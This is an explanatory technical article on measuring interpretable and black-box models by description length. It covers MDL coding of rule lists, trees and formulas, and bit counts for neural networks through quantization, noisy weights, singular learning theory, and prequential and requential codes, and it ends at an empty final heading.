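# Measuring explainable and black-box models in bits: the price of accuracy in description length

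## Models, codes and prices: the ideas needed

Description length is a measure of complexity from information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages. It is the number of bits needed to state something in a code fixed beforehand, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Rules, formulas and neural networks can all be written as strings of 0s and 1s, so the measure applies to all of them. Machine learning researchers use it to compare models that people can read with models they can't, and to ask how many extra bits a gain in accuracy requires.

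Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a complete model for predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The CORELS algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. Written as plain text at eight bits a character, the rules take fewer than 2,000 bits.

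Suppose a small neural network trained on the same records predicts correctly slightly more often than the rules. It has 10,000 weights stored at 32 bits each, so the weights alone take 320,000 bits, about 318,000 more than the rules. Both counts are crude, since a code designed for rules would shorten the rules' description and rounding the weights would shorten the network's. Choosing between the models means deciding whether the small gain in accuracy justifies the extra bits.

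### Three lengths that share a name

People who call a model "complex" may mean any of three lengths. The length of the model is the number of bits needed to write it down so that another computer can run it. The length of an explanation is the number of bits in the text, diagram or simpler model that someone offers to explain the model. The length of the data, given the model, is the number of bits needed to record what happened for a receiver who already has the model and can use its predictions. More accurate predictions reduce this last length because they leave less to record.

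The lengths of the model, the data and the explanation can change independently. The network takes 320,000 bits whether its explanation is a sentence or a book. A better-trained network of the same size shortens the description of the data without changing the length of the model. The length of a description also depends on its language and its reader. For example, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) divides the length of an explanation into a structural cost, which depends only on the model, and a "subjective alignment cost" for interpreting what the model's components mean.

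Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, likewise treat an AI system, its explanation and its performance as separate objects. They call an explanation completely faithful only if a suitable interpretation program can use it and the input to compute the system's output probabilities to any desired precision. A weaker test would require only that different systems get different explanations. Serial numbers would pass that test, since "network 7" identifies one network in very few bits, but they convey nothing about how a network behaves.

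### Readable models and surrogate explanations

A readable model is built so that a person can follow all of its working. The arrest rules are readable, and they are their own explanation, so the model and a faithful explanation of it have the same length. A black-box model also has a full description, but it is too large or tangled for a person to follow. Rudin also uses the term for models that their owners keep secret, such as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use and that has more than 130 factors. According to Rudin, COMPAS predicts about as well as the three rules and, judging from its documentation, people could read it if the company published it. Secrecy doesn't make a model longer, so only the complicated kind of black box matters for counting bits.

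A surrogate explanation is a simpler model that imitates a black box. An analyst might fit a short decision tree to the network's predictions instead of to the actual arrests. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches the network's behavior. Rudin argues that no surrogate can match perfectly, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. A surrogate that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. Suzuki and Wang draw a milder lesson and recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behavior that matter for its use.

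A short surrogate may also match most of a model's outputs but describe a different computation. For example, most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Both factors correlate with race in the data Rudin describes, so a surrogate that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions and still give a false account of how the model reached them.

A network explained by a 2,000-bit surrogate is still a 320,000-bit model, and whoever deploys it runs all 320,000 bits. If the surrogate predicts arrests well enough to replace the network, it is a readable model, and we should count its own errors on the real outcomes.

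### Bits and code words

Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, begins with the simplest case: singling out one of N possibilities takes log₂ N bits. Eight possibilities take three bits. When some outcomes are more common than others, a code can do better by giving the common ones short code words. Suppose a weather station reports one of four conditions each day:

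| Condition | Probability | Code word | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Rain | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| Snow | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| Fog | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

A report takes an average of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if the four code words had equal length. No code word is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split the message 0100111 into dry, rain, dry, fog without separators. Codes with this property are called prefix codes.

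Each length in the table equals log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the condition. Once 0 stands for "dry", no other code word may start with 0, so this one-bit word uses up half of all possible strings. A two-bit word uses up a quarter, and a word of L bits uses up a share of 2⁻ᴸ. The shares, like probabilities, cannot add up to more than one. Setting each condition's share equal to its probability gives 2⁻ᴸ = p, or L = log₂(1/p).

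Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that every probability distribution has a prefix code with these lengths, apart from rounding, and every prefix code has a corresponding distribution. If the outcomes follow the distribution, no other code has a shorter average length. If they don't, the average is longer than it needs to be. For example, if the four kinds of weather were equally common, the code in the table would average 2.25 bits a day, more than the plain two-bit code. Rounding matters little. A probability of 0.3 corresponds to 1.74 bits, and a single code word must have a whole number of bits, but encoding a long run of outcomes together adds at most one bit of rounding to the whole run.

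The code has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, someone could assign the single digit 1 to whatever sequence occurred and claim to have compressed it to one bit. A code fixed in advance is unlikely to save many bits by luck. For a run of fair coin tosses, Grünwald puts the chance of saving more than 20 bits below one in a million.

### Log loss

Since probabilities correspond to code lengths, bits can also measure how well a model predicts. If a model gave probability p to the outcome that occurred, its loss on that case is log₂(1/p) bits. The average over all cases is the model's log loss. For example, if a model puts the chance of no arrest at 80%, its loss is 0.32 bits if no arrest follows and 2.32 bits if one does. A model that puts every yes-or-no question at 50% has a loss of exactly one bit per case, and a model that gives zero probability to something that then happens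 has an infinite loss.

Log loss is a stricter measure than the share of correct predictions because it takes confidence into account. Suppose three models are each right in nine cases out of ten. The first always gives its favored outcome a probability of 90%, and its log loss is 0.47 bits. The second always gives 60%, and its log loss is higher, at 0.80 bits, because it is underconfident. The third always gives 99.9%, and its rare errors add so much that its log loss is 1.00 bits, no better than giving both outcomes 50%.

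A rule list that answers only yes or no needs probabilities before it has a usable log loss. The usual way to supply them is to attach one to each rule, such as the share of people matching that rule whom the police later arrested. These probabilities are part of the model and add to its length.

### The two-part code

A two-part code describes data by stating a model first and then the data with the model's help. Its total length is

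L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the length of the model M in bits and L(D|M) is the length of the data D given the model. For a model that predicts outcomes, L(D|M) is the log loss per case multiplied by the number of cases.

In one of Grünwald's examples, a sequence of 10,000 binary digits has four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern. Written out literally, it takes 10,000 bits. A two-part code can first state the number of 1s, here 2,000. That number lies between 0 and 10,000, so 14 bits are enough to state it. The code then uses the model "each digit is a 1 with probability 1/5" to encode the digits in about 7,219 bits. The total, including the 14 bits for the model, is about 7,233 bits, nearly 2,800 fewer than the literal version.

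Without L(M), a model could get a perfect score by storing the data. Grünwald describes a model that stores all the digits but the last as its starting state and then predicts the last one with certainty. Its L(D|M) is zero, but it is little more than a copy of the data and would predict nothing about a new sequence. The two-part code counts the length of this copy in L(M).

Rissanen's *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978) applied this accounting to choosing models. The number of digits needed to write down a series of observations depends on the model assumed, so Rissanen proposed picking the model that gives the shortest description. This minimum description length principle determines both the model's structure, such as how many terms it has, and the values of its parameters. Grünwald defends it as a strategy rather than an assumption that the world is simple. He argues that with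 little data, a simple model tends to predict better than an elaborate one fitted to accidents of the sample, and that as data accumulate, the principle may select increasingly elaborate models.

The model's term in the sum is more arbitrary than the data's, though. Once a model assigns probabilities, the data have one natural code, the one behind log loss. Models have no such code, so the same model can be long in one code and short in another. Later versions of the principle remove much of this arbitrariness by replacing the two parts with a single code for a whole family of models, but this works only for families that meet certain mathematical conditions.

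### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object and then stops, when run on a chosen universal computer (one that can imitate any other computer). For example, a 43-character program in a simple programming language can print the block 0001 repeated 2,500 times. At eight bits a character, the complexity of those 10,000 digits in that language is at most 344 bits. A sequence of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that contains the whole sequence and prints it.

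That last case shows how the word "complexity" can mislead. According to the notebook entry *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015), the measure is highest for completely random objects, which have no structure for a model to capture. The exact value also depends on the chosen computer, and no program can calculate it for every object. In practice, people therefore use narrower codes for rules, polynomials or network weights, whose lengths they can compute.

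### The price of a constraint

In economics, a shadow price is the change in the best attainable result when a constraint loosens by one unit. Suppose a bakery can run its oven for 40 hours a week, and its best plan earns $2,000. With 41 hours, its best plan would earn $2,030. The shadow price of oven time is then $30 an hour, even if nobody sells oven time, and the baker should pay no more than that for the extra hour. This value applies only near the current 40 hours. The sixtieth hour may be worth nothing because the bakery has run out of customers. Since the shadow price compares best plans, it also excludes gains from fixing a poor one, such as the extra $200 a baker might earn by rearranging a wasteful schedule.

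For models, description length takes the place of money, and the constraint is a required level of accuracy. Write A(M) for the accuracy of model M and a for the level required. The problem is to

minimize L(M) subject to A(M) ≥ a.

Let B(a) be the answer, the fewest bits with which any available model reaches accuracy a. The shadow price of accuracy is the rate at which B(a) rises as a rises: the extra bits of description for one more unit of accuracy. Equally, it is the number of bits saved by asking for one unit less. The standard way to solve such a problem is to fold the requirement into the quantity being minimized,

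L(M) + μ(a − A(M)),

where the multiplier μ is a penalty in bits for each unit by which accuracy falls short. If B(a) is a smooth curve that gets steeper as a rises, there is a value of μ at which the minimum just meets the requirement, and that value is the shadow price. Its unit depends on the measure of accuracy. It may be bits per percentage point of correct predictions, or bits of model per bit of log loss removed from each case.

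CORELS uses a closely related multiplier, λ. It minimizes the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules, so λ is the increase in error an analyst would accept to have one fewer rule. At λ = 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The analyst chooses λ in advance, based on how much they value brevity, whereas a shadow price depends on which models are available and how long each one is. CORELS also measures size in rules rather than bits.

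For the same reason, dividing the network's extra 318,000 bits by its gain in accuracy would give an average price between two particular models, not the shadow price. A much shorter model might predict just as well as the network.

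## Counting the bits of rules, trees and formulas

Encoding rules as plain text at eight bits a character is wasteful, because most of the bits spell out words like "if" and "prior offenses" that a sender and receiver could agree on in advance. Once they do, a rule list needs bits only for its structure, features and numbers. The structure and features are choices from finite lists, and choosing among N items takes log₂ N bits. The digits of a number such as 0.31274… continue indefinitely, so encoding it also requires choosing how many to keep.

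### How many digits a number needs

A probability estimated from n cases is uncertain by roughly 1/√n. With 10,000 cases, digits past the second decimal place mostly reflect sampling noise. We can therefore divide the range from 0 to 1 into √n steps and encode the probability as the nearest one, which takes log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits. For 10,000 cases, that means 100 steps and 6.64 bits.

For a probability of about 0.3, rounding to the nearest hundredth adds about 0.3 bits, on average, to the description of all 10,000 outcomes. With rounding to thousandths, the probability would take 3.3 more bits to state, and the extra precision could remove only that 0.3 bits. Rounding to tenths would save 3.3 bits on the probability but add about 29 bits to the description of the outcomes.

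*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) derives the best rounding step for any fitted number. Let Δ be the step and I the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the number moves away from its best value. Rounding adds IΔ²/24 nats to the description length on average, and stating the number adds −ln Δ nats plus a constant (one nat is 1.44 bits). The sum is smallest at Δ = √(12/I). Since I grows in proportion to n, the number of data points, the best step shrinks as 1/√n, so each number should be stated with one more bit whenever the data quadruple.

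### A rule list in 67.5 bits

Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 loans, each with 20 yes/no features, and predicts which borrowers will fail to repay:

1. If the borrower has missed payments before and has no savings, the chance is 45%.
2. Otherwise, if the borrower is self-employed and the loan exceeds a year's income, it is 20%.
3. Otherwise, if the borrower is under 25 and has no co-signer, it is 12%.
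4. For everyone else, it is 3%.

The code uses 3 bits for the number of rules before the final catch-all, enough for eight possibilities, and 2 bits per rule for its number of conditions. Each condition takes log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits to identify a feature and 1 bit to specify whether the answer must be yes or no. The four probabilities take 6.64 bits each. The first column of figures below gives the total. The other two columns change only the list of features that the code can refer to.

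| Part of the model | 20 features | 2,000 features | 20 features and one composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Conditions per rule | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| The conditions | 31.9 | 71.8 | 27.0 |
| Four probabilities | 26.6 | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Total bits | 67.5 | 107.4 | 62.5 |

With 2,000 candidate features, naming one takes 10.97 bits, and the same three rules take 40 bits more. The extra bits have a statistical purpose, because many more pairs among 2,000 features will match the outcomes by luck, and a rule should therefore have to save more bits before it is added. *Finding Good Itemsets by Packing Data* (2019), which builds decision trees by description length, also notes that the threshold for using an item rises with the number of items. But a loan officer reading the finished list sees the same three rules and none of the other 1,994 features.

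In the last column, the bank already keeps a flag for borrowers with missed payments and no savings. The first rule then needs one condition instead of two, and the model shrinks by 5 bits. Writing the flag's definition into the model would take more than 10 bits, so the model is shorter only because the flag is already in the vocabulary and its definition isn't counted. A more extreme vocabulary might include the yes/no output of a neural network. A list with the single rule "if the network outputs yes" would take 23.7 bits, and its reader would learn almost nothing about how the predictions are made. A general theorem limits how much a change of language can alter a model's length, but that limit can easily exceed the length of a model this small.

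### Trees and linear models

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds a prediction. *Learning Bayesian Networks with Local Structure* (2013) uses a code that Quinlan and Rivest proposed in 1989. One bit marks each node as a leaf or a question, and further bits identify the feature each question uses. With the bank's 20 features, a tree with three questions and four leaves takes 7 bits for its shape, 13.0 for its features and 26.6 for its probabilities, or 46.5 in all. The probabilities take more than half of the total, and the paper likewise finds that they account for most of the length.

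Questions about quantities such as age also need a threshold. *Conditional Density Estimation with Histogram Trees* (2024) assigns shorter codes to coarse thresholds, such as the median, and uses roughly one more bit each time the grid of possible thresholds becomes twice as fine.

Converting a tree to a rule list, or a rule list to a tree, can lengthen the description. If the four-leaf tree has two different second questions, it becomes a rule list of 56.9 bits, about 10 more than before. The bank's rules grow much more when converted to a tree. The first rule does not apply if a borrower fails either of its two conditions, and the tree needs a separate copy of the remaining rules for each case. The resulting tree has 14 questions, 15 leaves and a length of 189 bits, though it makes the same predictions as the 67.5-bit list.

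A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Its code specifies how many features it uses, which ones, and their weights. If each weight needs ½ log₂ n bits, a model with three of the 20 features and a constant term takes about 41 bits. A model with all 20 takes about 144 bits, nearly all of them for the weights.

### Choosing rule lists by length

*Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists* (Proença and van Leeuwen, 2019) presents Classy, an algorithm that searches for the rule list with the shortest total description of model and data. Its code resembles the bank's, except that it sets no upper limit on the number of rules or conditions and gives small numbers shorter code words. In one example, it sorts 101 animals into seven classes using 35 yes/no variables. The rule list has four rules with one condition each, plus a catch-all. It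 takes 31.12 bits to encode, and the animals' classes take another 110.36.

Those 31.12 bits include no probabilities. Classy encodes the data with a prequential code, in which the receiver starts by treating all seven classes as equally likely and updates the probabilities after each animal. The bits needed to learn the probabilities are therefore counted in the data's part of the sum. The first rule covers 18 animals without a backbone, 10 of one class and 8 of another, and encoding their classes takes 32.46 bits. A receiver who already knew the final proportions would need only 17.8. Learning the probabilities accounts for the other 14.6 bits, which is close to the 12.5 bits that the half-log rule gives for six free numbers and 18 cases.

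Proença and van Leeuwen tested Classy on 17 datasets with between 150 and 48,842 cases. They measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random member of a class above a random non-member. Classy tended to predict new cases better on datasets whose training data it compressed more, with a correlation of −0.92 between compressed size and AUC. Much of this correlation may only reflect that some datasets are easier than others. Comparisons within datasets are stronger evidence. When they varied the pool of candidate rules, the shortest description and the best AUC came at the same setting in 12 of the 17 datasets.

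The lists were short but sometimes much less accurate than larger models. On a dataset of handwritten digits, Classy used 221 conditions and classified 92% of cases correctly, while the decision-tree program C5.0 used 2,934 and reached 96%. On chess endgames, Classy reached 50% accuracy with 483 conditions, and C5.0 reached 78% with 48,826. The code may not be the only cause of that gap, since Classy added rules greedily and considered only those with up to four conditions.

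Short rules in a list can also be harder to read than they look. The bank's third rule applies only to borrowers who are under 25, have no co-signer and match neither of the first two rules. In *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) remove these hidden conditions by letting every rule apply as printed. If a case matches two rules, their model predicts from all the training cases that match either one. This makes the predictions worse when overlapping rules disagree, so choosing by description length favors rules that agree where they overlap. On their benchmarks, the method learned simpler models than other rule learners and predicted competitively.

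### Formulas

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits data. In Bartlett and colleagues' code, a formula is a tree of symbols, and one with k nodes and n distinct symbols takes k log₂ n bits, plus the bits for its numbers. The straight line θ₀ + θ₁x has five nodes: a plus, a times, x and two fitted numbers. The fitted numbers count as one kind of symbol, so n is 4 and the structure takes 5 × log₂ 4 = 10 bits. This count is slightly too low, as Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes the receiver already knows which symbols the formula uses.

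An expression's length also depends on which symbols the code includes. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, points out that tan(x) is shorter than sin(x)/cos(x) if the code has a symbol for the tangent. By the formula above, tan(x) takes 2 bits and sin(x)/cos(x) takes 10, although they are the same function.

Most symbolic regression programs search partly at random and can miss good formulas. Exhaustive symbolic regression instead tries every formula up to a set size. Using x, fitted numbers and six operators, Bartlett and colleagues generated 5.2 million valid formulas of up to ten nodes, of which 134,234 were distinct. They fitted these to two datasets on how fast the universe has expanded, one with 32 measurements from aging galaxies and the other with 1,590 supernovae. For each dataset, more than 30 formulas gave a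 shorter total description than the equation of standard cosmology. The best was shorter by 10.3 bits for the galaxies and 7.1 bits for the supernovae.

The winning formulas nearly match the standard equation over the range of the data and win because they are simpler. Desmond does not take this as a refutation of standard cosmology, and he concludes that settling the question will take more data.

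With very little data, the choice of code can decide which formula has the shortest description. Desmond also searched for a formula for the energy curve behind inflation, a brief burst of expansion in the very early universe. Only three measured quantities are available to test such a formula. The shortest description used exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), where φ is the strength of the field that drives inflation. This formula has no fitted numbers and its structure takes just 9.5 bits, but Desmond thinks it is unlikely to come from a sensible physical theory. He then switched to a code learned from a catalogue of published theories, which gives familiar combinations of symbols shorter code words. With the same data, more conventional formulas such as θ₀(θ₁ + log(φ)²) then had the shortest descriptions.

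Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, also build prior experience into the code by basing each operator's length in bits on how often it appears in a collection of formulas. They add ½ log N for each fitted number and for the noise level, where N is the number of cases. They compared their description-length program with PySR, a popular alternative, on data from a straight line and from a constant, using 10 to 1,000 points and four noise levels. On the constant, their program always found the right form and PySR at its default settings never did. PySR looks for the point where extra complexity stops improving accuracy much, and a constant can't be that point because it is the simplest formula. On the line, both did well at low noise. At high noise, PySR fitted elaborate curves, while their program sometimes chose a formula that was too simple but predicted almost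 as well as the true one.

These two problems are very easy. Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, using seven known formulas. For each, they made 100 altered versions that fitted the noisy training data better than the true formula did, then checked how high each criterion ranked the true one. Its average rank was 61.7 by training error and 5.1 by description length. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which in effect adds a penalty of ½ log n per fitted number and none for structure, came close at 6.0 and ranked the true formula higher than description length did in four of the seven cases. Most of the improvement in rank therefore came from penalizing fitted numbers. Penalizing structure did produce the smallest formulas, and description length had the lowest or nearly the lowest test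 error on six of the seven problems. On the seventh, it favored formulas that were too simple.

In the test, both criteria also used the true noise level, which would not be known for real data. Soltani and colleagues cite a study by Ramlan and colleagues in which no criterion was reliable across all 20 real datasets.

### What cruder counts miss

Many researchers measure a model's size by counting rules, leaves or symbols. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst, 2025) scores each symbol in a formula: 1 for addition, a feature or a constant, 2 for division, 3 for a sine and 4 for a logarithm. The total is easy to compute, but a constant scores 1 whether it is 0.3 or 0.31274, and a feature scores 1 whether it comes from a list of 20 or 2,000. The scores also share no unit with prediction error, so an analyst who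 learns that one formula is three points simpler but slightly less accurate than another still needs a separate rule for choosing between them.

Counts are even less reliable for comparing different types of model. C5.0's 48,826 conditions on the chess data come from treating each path through its tree as a separate rule, so a question near the top counts once for every leaf below it. A code for trees encodes each question only once, and a tree of yes/no questions with the same number of leaves, 2,874, has only 2,873 questions.

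A formula's length in bits doesn't measure how familiar it is. In Desmond's example, sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) contain the same symbols, so Bartlett and colleagues' code gives them the same length. A physicist would recognize the first as the sum of two waves but would rarely have seen the second.

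## Counting the bits of a trained neural network

A neural network is a long list of numbers, so we could encode it like a linear model, with ½ log₂ n bits per weight. For a network with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters), that comes to about 15 bits per weight, or 1.5 billion bits. But the half-log rule assumes that the data determine each weight separately. In a network, many different settings of the weights give the same predictions, so some of the bits only distinguish between equivalent settings. Several codes are designed to omit these bits, and the lengths they give for the same network can differ by a factor of ten or more.

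### Weights times precision

The simplest count, already used for the arrest network, needs only the finished weights. At 32 bits per weight, 100 million weights take 3.2 billion bits. Engineers reduce this by rounding the weights after training, which is called quantization. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods reach 4 bits per weight or fewer with little loss of accuracy. At 4 bits per weight, the total falls to 400 million bits.

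This count measures the size of the network, regardless of how much it learned in training. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a network with billions of weights that starts from random values and then trains on a few data points. It has a short description, because a receiver could generate the same random values from a seed and repeat the few training steps. But the weights look like noise, and rounding can't bring them below one bit each.

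### Compressing until the loss rises

A second approach uses a chosen compression method to shrink the network as far as possible without raising its loss on test data by more than a set tolerance. The result is the size of the compressed network.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, count the bits of a trained network by rounding every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced levels. They look for the smallest number of levels that raises the loss per token by no more than 0.5. With 16 levels, each weight takes 4 bits.

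The bit count depends on the tolerance and on how good the compression method is. A tolerance of 0.5 is generous. Language-model losses are usually measured in nats, and a rise of 0.5 nats means the model typically assigns the correct next token about 40% less probability than before. The count is then for a noticeably worse network than the original.

### Noisy weights

In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed describing each weight by a bell curve instead of a rounded value. The width of the curve shows how much random noise can be added to the weight before the predictions get worse. Before seeing any data, the sender and receiver agree on a starting curve that describes the weights they expect.

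The sender draws a value from the weight's own curve and encodes it with the starting curve. Stating the value precisely takes many bits, but most of them only record the random draw. The sender can use part of another message to make that draw, and gets those bits back because the receiver can later recover that part. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call this the bits-back argument. The net message length is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the weight's own curve to the starting curve. In general, the KL divergence from Q to P is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes that follow Q with a code designed for P.

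Suppose the starting curve is centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and training moves a weight to 0.5. If the weight tolerates noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes 2.8 bits to describe. If it tolerates noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes 0.6 bits. A weight that has no effect on the predictions can keep the starting curve and needs no bits.

The weakness is the starting curve. Yang and colleagues point out that it would have to capture the complex dependencies among the weights, but in practice people usually treat each weight separately. Suppose a network uses two weights only through their product. Doubling one and halving the other changes nothing, but noise in either weight alone changes the product, so a code that treats them separately uses bits to encode both.

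### Redundancy in place of the parameter count

Urdshals and colleagues deal with such dependencies by measuring all the weights together. They extend the minimum description length principle with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different parameter values can give identical predictions.

Let V(ε) be the share of all possible weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best. Specifying a region with that share takes log₂(1/V(ε)) bits. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε raised to a power λ, the learning coefficient. With n cases, we can't distinguish settings whose losses differ by much less than 1/n, so it is sensible to make ε proportional to 1/n. Describing the network then takes about λ log₂ n bits.

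In a model without redundancy, λ is half the number of parameters, so the half-log rule holds. Two separate weights have λ = 1 and take 13.3 bits with 10,000 cases. If only their product matters, λ is ½ and they take 6.6 bits together. Some shapes of the loss reduce λ further.

The full theorem concerns the excess length of a two-part code over the code we would use if we knew the true distribution of the data. It puts this excess at

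λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where m is a whole number that also depends on the shape of the loss near its minimum. The theorem assumes that the cases are independent and that some setting of the network matches the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that natural text doesn't satisfy the independence assumption.

They tested the idea on models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. They estimated λ by moving the weights randomly around their trained values and recording how much the loss rose. Within each model, copies with a higher estimate needed more rounding levels. Over selected stretches of training, a straight line fitted this relationship with an R² of at least 0.98. Splitting the weight matrices into products of smaller ones gave a similar but looser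 pattern, which flattened late in the training of the largest model. Copies with a higher estimate also mostly tolerated less noise, provided the noise was proportional to each weight.

The straight lines are weaker evidence than their R² suggests. The theory predicts that bits per weight rise in proportion to λ, but the lines relate λ to the number of levels, and the number of bits is the logarithm of the number of levels. Either relationship can look straight over a narrow range. λ and the number of levels also both rise during training, and plotting the levels against training steps gives similar curves.

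The estimates of λ are only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights, and Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic. Taken literally, they would mean that the largest model needs less than a millionth of a bit per weight. For now, the method can track how one network changes during training, but it can't give a believable total in bits.

### Prequential coding

Another way to avoid the problem is to encode the training instead of the weights. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. If all classes are equally likely, the labels take 166,000 bits. A network with a million weights at 4 bits each takes 4 million bits, so a two-part code that stores these weights is longer than a plain list of the labels.

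Prequential coding, which the rule learner Classy uses for its class probabilities, never sends the weights. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe the procedure for a network:

1. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks, the same training program and the same inputs, such as the photographs. Only the sender has the labels.
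2. The sender encodes the first label using the probabilities that the network currently predicts, which takes as many bits as the network's loss on that label.
3. The receiver's network predicts the same probabilities, so the receiver can decode the label.
4. Both train their networks on that label in exactly the same way, so the two copies stay identical.
5. They repeat this for every label. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and the trained network.

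The total length is the sum of the losses during training, which is the area under the training loss curve. In 2018, Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier showed that this code could compress the data and a deep network together. They argued that the total must contain the network's description length, since the receiver ends up with the network. But as Yang and colleagues note, Blier and Ollivier didn't work out how much of the total describes the network.

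The usual estimate of how much information a network took from its training data is the length of the prequential code minus the bits the finished network would need for the same data. Suppose the arrest network, with 10,000 weights, learns from 10,000 records in a single pass. Its loss averages 0.9 bits per record over the first 1,000 records, 0.7 over the next 2,000 and 0.6 over the last 7,000, where it has leveled off. The prequential code takes 900 + 1,400 + 4,200 = 6,500 bits. The finished network would need 0.6 bits per record, or 6,000 in all. The difference is the area between the loss curve and its final level, and it arises because the network was still learning when it encoded the earlier records. The estimate is therefore 500 bits, while the stored weights take 320,000.

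If the labels are random, the loss never falls during the first pass and the area is zero. If the pattern is very simple, the loss drops quickly and the area is small. The area is large only when the loss falls substantially over a long stretch of training, which happens when there is a lot to learn.

When a network goes over its data several times, the bit count depends on which data are used to measure the final loss. Donoway and colleagues use new cases, so their measure counts only what carries over beyond the training data. Yang and colleagues use the training data, so their measure also counts what the network memorized. Suppose a network memorizes 50,000 random labels in ten classes. It predicts new labels no better than chance, so Donoway and colleagues' measure is about zero, or negative if the network has become overconfident. Its loss on the training labels is almost zero, so Yang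 and colleagues' measure is at least about 166,000 bits.

The subtraction gives an estimate rather than a code, because no receiver could rebuild the network from those 500 bits alone. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add that both numbers in the subtraction may exceed the lengths of the shortest possible descriptions, so their difference isn't necessarily an upper limit on the network's description length.

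Yang and colleagues do prove such a limit for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. On average, their measure is at least the description length of the weights in a particular code that gives short code words to weights the training program tends to produce. Their measure also tracked the gap between training and test error on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, with correlations of 0.9 or higher.

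### Requential coding

Prequential coding uses most of its bits to encode the exact data, although many other samples from the same source would have trained the network about as well. Requential coding, which Qiu and colleagues introduced, replaces the data with a substitute that takes fewer bits to send.

It uses two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher trains on real data and stays with the sender. The student is the network being encoded, and the sender and receiver each have a copy. At every step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate training examples from a shared random seed. The sender goes through them and is more likely to accept a candidate the higher its probability under the teacher relative to the student. This makes the accepted example a random draw from the teacher's distribution. The sender transmits only the accepted candidate's number. The receiver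 regenerates that candidate, and both copies of the student train on it.

The number takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student. If the student's probability of rain is 50% and the teacher's is 80%, encoding a day of weather drawn from the teacher takes 0.28 bits, compared with one bit using the student's probabilities. When the two networks agree, it takes almost no bits, however unpredictable the weather is.

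Each message also has an overhead, which Qiu and colleagues bound by 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits, so sending many examples in one message reduces the overhead per example. For 10,000 such days in one message, the overhead adds at most about 28 bits to the 2,781.

Qiu and colleagues compared the codes on networks with 100 million weights, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images:

| Code | What the measurer needs | Length in bits |
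|---|---|---|
| Weights at 32 bits | Finished network | 3.2 billion |
| Weights at 4 bits, assuming no loss of accuracy | Finished network | 400 million |
| Prequential code for network and data | Record of the training loss | More than 3.2 billion |
| Requential code | Joint training run of teacher and student | Less than 400 million |

The requential code was also shorter than the prequential estimate that subtracts the final loss. It took roughly one bit per weight for language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for making the best use of computing power.

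Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks had shorter descriptions at the same level of performance. They trained networks whose sizes spanned a factor of about 100 and measured the bits each had used by the time it matched the smallest network's final loss. Larger networks needed fewer bits because they learn more from each example. Groups of up to eight networks that averaged their predictions showed the same pattern. Part of the saving comes from extra computation, since larger networks take more work to decode. Even so, the number of weights is a poor guide to a black box's description length.

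The code describes the student exactly but the teacher only approximately, so an existing network has to be imitated before it can be measured. The total length can only grow during training, even if the student forgets what it learned. Sending a network this way is impractical because the number of candidates the sender has to search is about 2 to the power of the KL divergence, or 2²⁷⁸¹ for the 10,000 days of weather. Qiu and colleagues instead measure the length without sending anything. They draw examples directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times as much computing as ordinary training.

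### Epiplexity

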